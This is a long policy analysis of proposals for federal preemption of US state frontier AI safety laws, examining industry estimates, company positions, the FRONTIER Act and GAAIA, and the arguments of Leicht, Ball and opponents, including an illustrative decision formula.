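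The smaller figure, $39 billion, comes from cheaper contracts. The government will spend about $1.3 trillion over the decade on professional services such as consulting and accounting. Wagener cites CCIA's own research for the claim that workers who use AI are 15% more productive. He assumes, without offering evidence, that uniform rules would increase the use of AI in these firms by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a 3% gain in productivity, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.

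The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener starts with a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. That would be worth about $660 billion in 2035 alone. He assumes the gain grows steadily until then and that the Treasury collects 17.3% of it each year.

Wagener's calculation wrongly credits preemption with the entire benefit of AI. Penn Wharton forecast the effect of AI on the economy, and Wagener relabels the result as GDP "with federal preemption", as if AI would add nothing to GDP by 2035 while state laws remained in force. He claims less in his text, where he writes that without preemption adoption would probably slow significantly and most of the benefits would arrive after the decade was over. If preemption were responsible for a tenth of the gain, the extra revenue would be about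 $56 billion, but Wagener gives no evidence of what the share would be.

The total is also very sensitive to his choice of forecast. Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), the same method gave him a total of no more than $269 billion. In the later version, the savings on contracts fell from $65 billion to $39 billion, but the tax revenue rose from $204 billion to $561 billion because he counted about $3.2 trillion of extra output over the decade instead of $1.2 trillion.

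CCIA is not a neutral source either, since it lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, as CFO Dive notes. Wagener estimated the effect of removing every state law that targets AI, so even if his number were sound, it would not measure the value of a bill like the FRONTIER Act, which preempts state law on only three subjects.

### Small companies

Differing state laws plausibly hurt small companies most. A company has to pay a lawyer to read a new statute whether it has ten customers or ten million, so the cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* argues that established firms with large legal departments can cope with many differing state laws, while startups short of capital cannot. Schruers adds that some services may leave states where compliance is too difficult.

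The evidence for the size of this effect is thin. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, reports that 65% of small businesses are concerned about rising litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. The survey measures worry, and the Chamber is campaigning on the issue. Crenshaw also cites a rule on algorithms from California's privacy regulator, projected to cost businesses more than half a billion dollars. That cost comes from one demanding rule in one state, and Congress could impose the same cost by adopting the rule nationally.

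The argument about small firms hardly applies to frontier safety laws, because the heavier duties generally fall on the largest developers. A startup that builds a product on someone else's model might pay slightly more to use that model.

### How many state laws concern frontier developers

Wagener also counts 1,134 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025 and 131 that became law. His data come from a list that the National Conference of State Legislatures updated on 10 July 2025, so the count covers roughly the first half of the year. It includes AI bills of every kind, and Ball and Rozenshtein observed that many 2024 state bills were minor, such as those creating committees to oversee a state's own use of AI.

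The 131 laws include none of the three frontier safety laws, because California, New York and Illinois adopted theirs after the list's date. Some of the 131 may affect model developers in other ways, as Texas's TRAIGA does. In Wagener's table, Texas has the most new laws, with 12, followed by North Dakota and Utah with 10 each. California has three. Wagener predicts that every state could keep passing two or three AI laws a year, each conflicting with another state's, until AI adoption slows "to a crawl", but he does not name any two laws that conflict now.

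The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois are also similar. The Business Software Alliance's *Preemption With Precision* (2026) notes that New York planned to amend its RAISE Act "to purposefully align it more closely with California". OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds "common requirements" in all three laws and proposes them as the foundation for a federal one. This weakens the complaint about a patchwork, because a company that has written a safety framework for California can use most of it in New York and Illinois. The similarity makes it easier for Congress to copy the state laws, but it also means companies would gain less from a federal one.

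Supporters of a national rule can answer that this agreement is voluntary and may not last. Illinois has already added independent audits, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce his safety bill in Utah. Lehane warned in July of "policy creep" if states do not keep to the same core elements. The worry is reasonable, but a state that adds an audit requirement gives developers more work without making it impossible for them to comply with California's law.

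### What the companies have said

OpenAI has asked for preemption most explicitly, and what it offers in return has changed. In March 2025 it proposed protecting companies from state rules on frontier model security if they voluntarily let the government review their models, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. By June 2026 it wanted mandatory federal duties. It said Congress should preempt state laws on the same frontier risks once a "comprehensive federal framework" was in place, and leave the states subjects such as youth protection and energy. In the terms used for the federal bills, this is a ceiling limited to frontier safety.

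OpenAI went further in September. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and urged Congress to pass it before adjourning. Until then, he wrote, states should continue to "raise the bar", and OpenAI endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to support. Lehane did not mention preemption, but he described the June blueprint, which asks for preemption, as the path to a federal law. This suggests that OpenAI had not dropped the request.

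Google's position is vaguer. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, which the company published in June 2026, argues that the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on national security. It proposes an industry-funded regulator supervised by a federal agency, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the body that polices stockbrokers. Google notes that it has supported state laws on safety frameworks, and the paper never mentions preemption.

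Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was criticizing the federal government when he described "regulation without transparent or complete rules". The Trump administration had just restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI without publishing any standard for doing so. Smith wanted Washington to have better tools than export controls and to use them lightly. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) presents his remark as criticism of the current patchwork, but he did not discuss state laws in the original interview, *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* (Nolan, 2026).

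Meta has offered the least on frontier safety. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Mark Zuckerberg rejected government review before release in an August 2026 essay and did not mention outside audits. He wants companies to share partly trained models and technical staff with the government during training instead. Meta's own board would approve the safety criteria for releases, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

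Meta appears to want preemption. In June it dropped its opposition to the Kids Online Safety Act, which it had helped to defeat two years earlier. *Why Did Meta Change Its Mind*, citing a Politico report, attributes the reversal partly to a plan to combine the bill with provisions overriding state AI laws. This evidence of motive is second-hand, but it is consistent with Meta's funding of political committees that fight state AI regulation.

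Anthropic, by contrast, opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal.

### What the industry would accept in return

OpenAI's list of acceptable duties is the longest. It includes annual compliance audits, incident reports, security for model weights, whistleblower protection and penalties for violations. OpenAI would also accept mandatory testing of the most capable models by CAISI before public release, once CAISI has the staff to do it. But CAISI could only recommend changes, not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The FRONTIER Act's emergency suspension power therefore goes further than what OpenAI offered in June.

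Google would also accept incident reporting and annual audits, with more protection for the company. The first audits would check only whether a developer had followed its own framework. Companies could respond to the findings before the auditor finalised the report, which would go confidentially to the new regulator. Schruers wants lawmakers to define what an audit measures before they require one, and suggests borrowing from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

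BSA would accept mandatory safety frameworks and disclosure, with preemption limited to issues Congress has legislated on. It also suggested a much less demanding alternative, in which companies that met a voluntary federal disclosure standard would be exempt from state transparency laws.

Much of this is a smaller concession than it looks, because state law already imposes most of these duties on large developers. Compulsory federal testing would be a larger concession, because it is not among the duties that OpenAI attributes to the three state laws.

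The industry may also be able to win preemption by offering something other than frontier safety rules. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reported that any serious preemption effort would need to include protections for children online, and that Senator Blackburn was working with the White House on such a deal. Safety advocates could then lose the state laws they care about in exchange for a law on a different subject.

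Neither the companies that want preemption nor their trade associations have offered to accept a federal floor. Broadband Breakfast raised the question for CCIA two days before the December panel. A floor would not give Schruers the harmonised standard he wants, because companies would take on the federal duties and still have to meet any stricter state ones. They therefore have little reason to make concessions for it.

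## The case for trading preemption for a federal safety law

If the industry will make concessions only in exchange for preemption, safety advocates have to decide whether to accept that trade. Anton Leicht, who studies the politics of AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that they should, and quickly. He wrote the essay around the week of 6 October 2025, judging by its mention that Dean Ball had proposed a preemption statute "last week", a proposal that the Foundation for American Innovation's *Be It Enacted* (2025) dates to 2 October. The Senate had rejected the moratorium three months earlier, California had just adopted SB 53, and GAAIA came eight months later.

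Leicht calls the safety advocates' main opponents accelerationists, because they want AI developed fast and with little regulation. He thinks both camps are about to lose control of AI policy to people with other concerns, and should make a deal while they still can. Accelerationists would get broad preemption of state AI laws in exchange for giving safety advocates strong but narrow federal duties on frontier developers.

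### Why public concern might not help frontier safety

Leicht thinks safety advocates will gain much less influence from the public's growing worry about AI than many of them expect. Voters notice harms that affect their own lives, and in autumn 2025 those were threats to jobs and to children. Politicians respond with bills on those subjects, most of which would do nothing about a model that could help someone build a weapon.

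He grants that safety advocates are gaining on accelerationists, because hostility to AI favours regulation of every kind. But he thinks the alliance that beat the moratorium will not hold together behind a frontier safety bill. A union had good reason to oppose a moratorium that would have wiped out the laws it wanted, but that gives it no reason to push for audits of frontier models. Safety advocates could therefore beat the accelerationists and still get very little, because Congress would be legislating on other issues.

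They could instead stay in the larger coalition and add frontier provisions to its bills. A child-safety law might also strengthen CAISI, for example, or a jobs law might require more transparency from developers. Leicht expects sponsors to drop those provisions late in the negotiations, when they need to win over the industry or one hesitant member, because nobody powerful will defend them. He doubts that child-safety groups or unions would endanger their own bill to save a clause about catastrophic risk. This is plausible, but he gives no example of a coalition that dropped such a provision.

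Campaign money would make the problem worse. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman backed a new one, Leading the Future, with $100 million. It reportedly planned to copy Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had frightened many politicians out of opposing the industry. Leicht imagines Leading the Future calling congressional offices, reminding them of Fairshake and listing safety groups to avoid. Most offices would comply, because few voters care about frontier safety. The super PAC probably couldn't stop a popular child-safety bill, but it could get the frontier clauses removed. Child-safety groups might then conclude that working with safety advocates brings trouble, and stop inviting them to meetings. Leicht said none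 of what he described was happening yet.

Safety donors can spend money too, but Leicht doubts they could protect every member of Congress, and many members would rather keep AI money out of their races altogether. He qualified the forecast in April 2026, acknowledging in *Failing the Future* that the super PAC's attacks on Alex Bores, a New York candidate for Congress, had raised Bores's profile and brought him donations.

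Leicht also advised against waiting for the midterms. He wrote that even if sympathetic Democrats won, a partisan bill was unlikely to pass the Senate. The new Congress would not sit until January 2027, and he expected AI to be more capable and more politicised by then.

History gives some support to the idea of a limited window. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that federal regulation is most likely when an industry fears multiplying state requirements more than any single federal rule. The best moment seems to be after state laws start to conflict but before they become entrenched. But this pattern does not show when the window for AI will close. In July 2026, nine months after Leicht's essay, *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* argued that there was "more room than ever" for a deal in Congress on model development. Its reason, which Leicht had not considered, was that the White House's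 unpredictable blocking of model releases had made members of both parties want Congress more involved.

### Why accelerationists would pay

If safety advocates are losing influence, their opponents might reasonably ask why they should concede anything. Leicht's *The Devil You Know*, published a week after his first essay, discusses the "tech right", the technology investors and officials allied with Trump, including the White House adviser David Sacks. They offer the president expertise, money and business connections but few voters, so they are influential on subjects that other Republicans ignore, as most did with cryptocurrency.

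AI was ceasing to be such a subject. Job losses, electricity prices near data centres and harm to children would all set the tech right against other Republicans. By 2028, he thought, rivals in either party might accuse its leaders of selling out American workers to billionaires. Spending money to attack safety advocates would not address those threats. A super PAC also could not easily frighten politicians away from causes that voters care about, because a candidate can gain support when big technology companies attack them.

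Leicht also tells safety advocates that they would probably dislike whoever replaced the tech right. He expects the replacements to be populists who understand the technology poorly. He thinks the Republican party would then be less divided over AI, which would leave outsiders less room to influence policy.

This gives accelerationists a good reason to stop spending money against safety advocates, but a weaker reason to accept a safety law, since they could stop spending without one. In return for the law, safety advocates would stop opposing preemption, which is valuable to accelerationists only if that opposition is decisive. By Leicht's own account, people worried about every kind of AI harm joined in defeating the moratorium. Child-safety groups, unions and state officials could keep fighting preemption after the safety advocates stopped.

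Leicht accepts that other groups might block the deal. He suggests adding one or two lawmakers' favourite issues to it and dealing with child safety in a separate federal bill. Senator Blackburn's talks with the White House on preemption and child safety, which IAPP's *A View from DC* described in June 2026, were separate from the House's frontier draft. The talks fit his claim that politicians would rather bargain over children than over frontier models, but they also gave the industry someone else to bargain with for preemption.

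### The minimum price, and why he wants quiet talks

Leicht did not think copying SB 53 into federal law would be enough. Safety advocates already had SB 53, and he thought the risk of losing it was too small for them to endanger their alliances. He thought the deal would need at least something on the scale of "fairly hands-off pre-deployment testing" of models or light "entity-based regulation", which applies to a company as a whole, for instance because of how much it spends on AI, rather than to each model separately.

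In exchange, Congress would preempt state laws on frontier safety and on some other subjects where state laws seem likely to form a burdensome patchwork. Safety advocates would have to accept federal duties that cover fewer subjects than the preemption does. If they added provisions on jobs or children to please their allies, the industry would lose interest.

Safety advocates would therefore be trading away some laws that other groups want, which explains much of Leicht's advice on secrecy. If they offered a deal in public and it failed, their allies would remember the offer. Accelerationists might also see the offer as a sign of desperation and concede less. Leicht proposes starting with organisations that have few ties to the wider coalition. These organisations could signal that they are open to talks. Researchers would publish a counterproposal to Ball's, and more senior people would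 join as the talks became serious. Sponsors would come forward only once the bill had a real chance of passing. Groups with closer ties to the coalition would never have to endorse it. They could voice mild reservations in public while telling congressional offices that they would not fight it.

Leicht underrates the risk of that last step. Allies who discovered the private calls might be angrier than if the group had supported the bill openly, and he published the plan where they could read it.

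Leicht, in *A Coalition For The Future*, reports that people discussed this "grand bargain" in private at The Curve, a conference for AI researchers and policy specialists in Berkeley that October. Most people he met there would have enacted it if they could. They were a friendly sample, since they already shared an interest in frontier AI, but even there each camp suspected the other of planning to cheat. A few weeks later, people were testing possible deals in Berkeley and on Capitol Hill while both camps gave money to candidates and prepared their super PACs.

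### Dean Ball's draft statute

Shortly after leaving the Trump administration, Ball proposed the Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act in *Be It Enacted*, an issue of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. His bill would impose two disclosure duties on developers.

Companies that spent at least a set amount each year on AI research and development would have to publish how they test for and reduce frontier risks, a requirement Ball based on SB 53. Companies whose language models had at least a set number of monthly users would have to publish a model specification, which describes how the developer intends the model to behave and what constraints or biases the developer has imposed. They would also have to explain how they identify children and what they change for those users.

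The two tests would cover different companies. Ball expects Character.AI, which makes popular companion chatbots, to have enough users for the second duty but to spend too little on research for the first. Safe Superintelligence spends heavily on research and plans no public product until it has built a superintelligence, so it would have to explain its approach to risk but not publish a specification for a model the public can't use.

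In return, states could not enact laws aimed at AI developers on four subjects for three years:

- algorithmic pricing;
- algorithmic discrimination;
- disclosure mandates;
- mental health.

States could still decide how therapists or schools use AI, and what their own agencies buy. Laws that do not single out AI, including consumer-protection, civil-rights and privacy laws, would still apply to it. People could also still sue over many kinds of harm under the common law, the rules judges have built up through their decisions. Ball sees no need for new liability rules in the next few years.

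The bar on state laws would expire after three years, but the federal duties would be permanent. Those terms are better for safety advocates than the terms of either later House bill. GAAIA's main federal duties would reportedly have lapsed along with its preemption, and the FRONTIER Act's preemption has no end date.

Ball and Leicht disagree most about what developers should have to do. Ball would require developers to describe their precautions but would not set a standard for those precautions, because he expects prescriptive rules on frontier risk to cause more problems than they solve. He considers the disclosures a very modest requirement in exchange for three years of preemption. Leicht endorsed the exchange but thought developers should give more in return. So did Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, who liked the basic idea but wanted something "non-trivially stronger",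 especially on third-party audits, according to a passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten reproduced on a wiki page titled *Dean Ball*. The same passage describes the draft as a possible attempt to split safety advocates from the coalition against preemption by offering them a concession.

Both essays came well before the House bills, so neither is an endorsement of them. Leicht and Ball published a joint essay on 4 June 2026, the day GAAIA appeared, but it was about AI and jobs. By Leicht's 2025 terms, the FRONTIER Act is a good offer for safety advocates. It goes beyond SB 53 by adding outside audits and a power to suspend models, and it scales its duties to a company's spending, which resembles entity-based regulation. It also preempts less state law than he thought safety advocates would have to concede, covering only three subjects, all related to frontier safety. GAAIA was closer to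 the trade he described, with strong audits in exchange for broader preemption.

### The choice as a calculation

A short formula can express a safety advocate's decision. The version here is an illustration, with invented numbers that do not come from Leicht, Ball or anyone else in the debate. All values are in the same arbitrary units of safety benefit.

- F is the value of the federal law on offer.
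- E is the value of the existing state laws that the deal would override.
- N is the value of the future state laws that it would prevent.
- G is the extra value of a stronger federal law later.
- q is the chance of getting that stronger law if advocates refuse the deal.
- r is the chance of getting it if they accept.

An advocate who accepts gains F, loses E and N, and still has a chance r of gaining G. That comes to F − E − N + r·G. One who refuses keeps the state laws and has a chance q of gaining G, which is worth q·G. Accepting is therefore better when

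F − E − N > (q − r)·G.

The left side is what the deal is worth today. The right side is what it costs in lost chances of a better law.

Suppose F = 10, E = 3, G = 20, q = 0.3 and r = 0.2. Refusing then raises the chance of the stronger law by ten percentage points, which is worth 0.1 × 20 = 2.

| Terms of the deal | F − E − N | (q − r)·G | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, N = 4 | 10 − 3 − 4 = 3 | 2 | Accept |
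| Ceiling, N = 6 | 10 − 3 − 6 = 1 | 2 | Refuse |
| Floor, no stronger state law lost | 10 | 2 | Accept |

Under a ceiling, the answer changes when N passes 5. Nobody can measure N that precisely, because it depends on laws that no legislature has written yet. Under a floor, the advocate doesn't need to estimate E or N, because stronger state laws survive.

The formula also assumes that the later law would add to the first one. If it replaced the first, the advocate would lose F on getting G, which would lower the value of accepting by r × F, or 2. In the first row, that value would fall from 3 to 1, and refusing would be better. The floor would still be worth accepting, by 8 to 2.

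### Which terms people dispute

Leicht disagrees with other safety advocates mostly about q. Those who want to wait expect public concern to bring a stronger law. He expects it to bring laws about other things, so he thinks refusing gains little. If q were no higher than r, the right side would be zero and even the deal in the second row would be worth taking, by 1 to 0. His case for a quick deal therefore allows state laws some value, but it requires F to be larger than E and N together, so the minimum terms he would accept matter as much as his forecast.

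Ball's draft limits the loss from preemption by restricting it to three years and four subjects. But the federal law would also add little. By Ball's own account, most frontier developers already wrote the kind of safety documents it would require, and SB 53 already required their publication. The main gain would be the publication of model specifications, which many companies wrote but only OpenAI disclosed.

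People who want one national rule regardless of what Congress offers in return dispute the values of E and N. Castro, for example, regards many state AI laws as harmful. For someone who agrees with him, overriding those laws is a benefit, so E and N are negative and the deal is worth accepting even if F is zero.

Opponents of the 2026 proposals have attacked several terms at once. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, praised GAAIA's focus on catastrophic risk. But he told a reporter, in a story carried by ArcaMax, that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", which in the formula means F must at least equal E plus N. He thought GAAIA fell short because existing state laws did far more on child safety and consumer protection. Fiefia's objection that three years is a lifetime in AI is about N, as is Bullock's concern about the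 laws states would pass between 2027 and 2029.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, put F close to zero for the White House's March 2026 outline. He wrote that it would override state laws in the most important places and replace them with "essentially nothing". He could imagine accepting a well-written version that exempted state laws on frontier risk. That exemption would lower E and N without raising F.

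The FRONTIER Act offered much more, but Zvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, was still reluctant. A single Under Secretary of Commerce would be in charge of enforcing it, and if that official had no interest in doing so, the states could not step in. The act would then be worth far less than its text suggests. Because the preemption would be permanent, he wanted a lot in return.

Some advocates may also worry that r would fall after a deal. A company that already has a national rule has less reason to support a stronger one. If r were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the right side would double to 4 and the deal in the first row would no longer be worth accepting. But r could also rise, because a new federal regulator might find problems that lead Congress to strengthen the law.

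Supporters of narrow preemption try to improve the deal by narrowing the preemption clause. Each subject they remove from the clause lowers E and N, and making the federal law a floor brings both to zero for stronger state laws. But those losses are what the industry wants from the deal, so companies have less reason to accept a high F as the clause gets narrower.

### The cost of conceding for a bill that fails

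The formula compares passing a law with having no law, but advocates have to take a position before they know whether Congress will pass anything. Advocates who make a public concession can lose their allies' trust even if the bill fails.

In the first row of the table, accepting beats refusing by 3 − 2 = 1. Suppose the bill has a 20% chance of passing, and an advocate who supports it publicly loses trust worth 1 if it fails. The expected value of supporting it is then 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6. The advocate should stay silent, even though the deal would be worth accepting if the bill were certain to pass. With these stakes, a public concession is worthwhile only if the bill is more likely than not to pass.

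This is the strongest argument for Leicht's advice to negotiate quietly and commit late. If advocates waited to commit until the bill had an 80% chance of passing, the same stakes would give an expected result of +0.6. Private talks could also help at a 20% chance, but only if they cut the loss from failure from 1 to less than 0.25, and one leak to an ally could undo that reduction.

Accepting a floor beats refusing one by 10 − 2 = 8, so even with a 20% chance of passing, the expected result of supporting it is 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 1 = +0.8. Failure should also do less harm, because advocates who support a floor are not offering to give up their allies' stronger laws. They could back it in public if its chance of passing were better than one in nine. It is uncertain whether Trahan's version has even that chance, because it offers so little to the companies that want preemption.

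## The case for refusing preemption

On 18 June 2026, two weeks after GAAIA appeared, more than 130 organisations asked the leaders of Congress to reject it. The campaign group Demand Progress brought them together, and the signatories included Public Citizen, the Service Employees International Union and the Alliance for Secure AI. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) accepts that parts of the draft are worth having, but says Congress could pass them "on their own merits" and "should not have to buy them" by giving the industry preemption.

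The signatories would welcome a "strong federal floor", and Alan Butler of EPIC wants something close to that. The AFL-CIO is harder to satisfy. According to MeriTalk, its president, Liz Shuler, would applaud serious regulation of dangerous AI but called "any attempt to tie the hands of states" unacceptable. Her position is still compatible with a floor, which would let states protect workers better than Congress does.

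### States have the only binding rules

By the end of July 2026, three states had binding frontier safety laws and Congress had passed none. The White House had set up federal reviews of new frontier models in June, but made them voluntary. The signatories call the states "the only enforcers in the country doing anything" about AI harms. This is exaggerated for fraud and discrimination, where federal agencies can enforce general laws, but accurate for catastrophic risk.

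Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) told Roll Call that state lawmakers had been "a backstop for tech accountability" for two decades while Congress stalled. Senator Blackburn refused preemption in 2025 for a similar reason, after first co-sponsoring a five-year compromise version of the moratorium. She said in a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress (2025) that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework.

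In *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), Caleb Knapp of the Alliance for Secure AI adds that the patchwork has not appeared. Knapp points out that Illinois built on the laws in California and New York, and expects such states to set a "de-facto national standard". This is a good answer to the industry's complaint, but the similarity between the existing laws also makes them easier to give up. If Congress copied their common rules into federal law, the country would lose little protection at first. The larger loss would be the states' power to add to those rules later.

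### Three years is long in AI

Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, was talking about that power when he said three years is a lifetime in AI. He calls the states "laboratories of democracy" that can try different rules and give Congress examples to build on. Weinberg makes the same case in engineering terms in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*: "Parallel beats serial". Several legislatures working independently will cover ground that a single regulator would miss.

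The FRONTIER Act's history supports opponents of preemption. In November Trahan proposed rules on recursive self-improvement that the July text did not contain. If the July bill had already been law, states could not have added such rules where they concerned catastrophic risk, and Congress would have had to amend the act. The act's preemption clause also has no end date, so the objection applies more strongly to it than to GAAIA's three-year freeze.

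Rapid progress also makes it risky to go without federal rules. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored both versions, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office. He described the bill as imperfect and only a first step, but he wanted something that could pass. States do not always act quickly. Fiefia, for example, withdrew his own safety bill in 2026.

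### Companies could use vague clauses in court

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham, called GAAIA's clause "an incredibly broad preemption regime" at an ARI press conference, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). The June signatories fear that companies could recast almost any rule about an AI's behaviour as a rule about development, which amounts to the functional reading.

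Their better argument is that preemption could deter states from enforcing their laws even where judges would rule for the states. A state attorney general with a small budget may never bring a case that would mean years of litigation against some of the world's richest companies.

Their evidence is thinner. They say the industry is "already running the play", and cite a complaint that California's AB 1064, a bill on chatbots and children, would have forced companies to change how they train models. Their source is a blog post from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, not a company's argument in court. They also list laws in Arkansas, Iowa, Kansas and Kentucky that allow a self-driving vehicle to operate only if it can obey traffic laws and stop safely. Those laws set conditions for operating a vehicle, so GAAIA's savings clause for deployment and use would probably protect them.

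Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* describes a broader danger in the White House framework of March 2026, which would have Congress override state laws that impose "undue burdens" on AI and keep those of "general applicability". Neither phrase has an established meaning in preemption law. "Undue burdens" comes from constitutional cases on interstate commerce, in which courts weigh a state law's burden on trade against its local benefits. The framework mentions only the burden, so a judge might give no weight to the state's reasons for passing the law.

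The trap is that companies oppose laws written for AI by arguing that general law already covers it, then argue that general law does not fit AI when someone sues under it. In cases over suicide and violence, chatbot developers have said that product liability law does not apply because chatbots are services. They have also denied owing any duty of care to users who turn to chatbots for therapy.

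This is a strong objection to the White House framework, which would leave people with only the general laws that the companies contest. It is much weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which lets states keep writing AI-specific laws on use and deployment. If a chatbot case failed in court, a legislature could probably respond with a new statute. The essay's complaint that the framework offers states "remarkably little" in return does not apply to either House bill.

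Its warning about undefined terms does apply to the FRONTIER Act, which doesn't define what makes an obligation "new". Carson fears that courts could extend a clause meant for catastrophic risk to laws that protect patients and consumers. But better drafting could fix much of that. The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed GAAIA because its preemption clause was too broad, then backed the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors narrowed the clause, according to *ICYMI* from Lori Trahan's office. A federal floor would also produce lawsuits about whether state or federal law protects people more.

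### A weak law could make a better one harder to pass

Preemption is the main thing safety advocates can help the industry get. If they trade it for modest duties, they will have less to offer in the next negotiation, and members of Congress will be able to say they have already dealt with AI. Carson complained that GAAIA would turn the existing state "floor" into "a federal ceiling". The June signatories want "far stronger protections than the state laws" on every subject where Congress preempts state law.

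The offers made since 2025 give some support to refusing preemption. From the moratorium to Trahan's floor, each offer was mostly better than the last for people who held out, although the FRONTIER Act dropped GAAIA's sunset clause.

They still have no federal law, however, and other events also improved the offers. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that the April 2026 announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model, with its unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks, had motivated her to support GAAIA. Her floor came after her party had won both chambers.

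Bullock also thinks a poorly enforced law could help bring about stronger regulation later. Even if the Commerce Department neglected the statute at first, officials would have legal powers ready when a crisis made them want to act. That is a reason to value federal authority, but Congress could grant that authority without stopping the states from acting in the meantime.

### Congress rarely returns to a subject

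Weinberg, who founded the search engine DuckDuckGo, notes that Congress has not passed a general privacy law in "the entire life of the Internet". It has passed narrow measures, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but by his count it has passed no comprehensive technology law in a generation. If Congress passes a weak AI law, advocates cannot assume it will fix the law soon.

If federal law set a ceiling, a mistake by Congress would bind every state until Congress corrected it. That is the best reason to insist on a floor, because it holds even for someone who likes the federal duties and trusts the people who wrote them.

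But if Congress seldom acts, advocates who reject one bill may wait a long time for another. Keith reported that Fiefia told the December panel he was not confident Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within twelve months, and that Butler did not expect one either.

In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, University of Houston law professor Salib (2025) warned against rejecting a decent law in the hope of a perfect one. He was defending New York's RAISE Act against Frazier, Ball and Rozenshtein, who had objected to vague terms and small enforcement budgets in state safety bills. He replied that nearly any law has those faults, and he expected worse law or none if such bills failed. He also opposed preemption at the time, arguing that no patchwork existed because no state yet had a law on catastrophic risk, and that Congress could still override state laws later if they went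 wrong. He saw no prospect of federal safety rules under Trump.

Three states have since passed such laws, and members of both parties have introduced a federal one, the FRONTIER Act, so Salib's advice no longer clearly favours one side. While the federal law is only a bill, his advice favours keeping the state laws, which have already passed. If the bill came to a vote, an advocate who rejected it over a few vague terms would be making the mistake he described. However, unlike the RAISE Act, the FRONTIER Act would take power away from other states, so his reasoning favours it only if its duties are worth more than the state powers it removes.

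### The Fable 5 order

If Congress does not legislate, the executive branch can still act with whatever powers it can find. For example, its export-control order of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said officials had found "a narrow potential jailbreak", a way to get round a model's safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export-control law, which governs transfers of sensitive technology. The Commerce Department had stretched that law to cover merely using a model.

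Anthropic said that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

Bullock thinks the order shows that a federal law is urgent. Even if the danger was real, officials were caught by surprise, used powers not designed for AI and gave the company no due process. He expects the federal government to handle any serious national security risk from AI, because the states lack the money, expertise and constitutional role. But the federal government cannot build the expertise it needs in the days after an emergency begins. This is the main argument against refusing a deal and waiting, since state disclosure laws cannot govern how the Commerce Department uses export controls.

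Opponents of preemption can accept all of this and still oppose it, because state laws did not cause the Fable order and the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers would work just as well without Section 9(b). The order may even help them bargain, because it gave developers something to want besides preemption: written reasons, hearings and time limits before the government stops a model. It is unclear how much developers value these protections.

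The FRONTIER Act would not have ruled out a similar order either, if officials had claimed a ground other than imminent catastrophic risk. It would give its suspension power to the Secretary of Commerce, currently Howard Lutnick, who issued the Fable order and who, according to Bullock, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. Such an official might overreact in an emergency and neglect routine oversight.

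### What safety groups said about the two bills

In June, ARI, Public Citizen, Encode and others collected thousands of petitions against GAAIA's preemption clause from voters in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, as Americans for Responsible Innovation announced. The mood changed after she and Obernolte rewrote the bill. On 28 July her office published praise for the FRONTIER Act from people at nine organisations:

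- the Institute for Law & AI;
- Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI systems;
- the Alliance for a Better Future;
- the Alliance for Secure AI, which the release calls "Secure AI Now";
- the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI);
- Encode;
- the Carnegie Endowment, where Anton Leicht called the bill "actually worth going for";
- the Foundation for American Innovation;
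- the Canary Institute for AI Policy.

Several of them had criticised GAAIA, and some still had reservations. The table shows their views alongside those of ARI and Public Knowledge, which were not in the July release.

| Group | On GAAIA | On the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Called preemption "a generational mistake" | Welcomed some changes; objected that preemption was immediate and permanent |
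| Alliance for Secure AI | Asked Congress to reject it | Called it the strongest federal frontier bill to date, but not perfect |
| Encode | Petitioned against its preemption clause | Called it meaningfully better, with important issues remaining |
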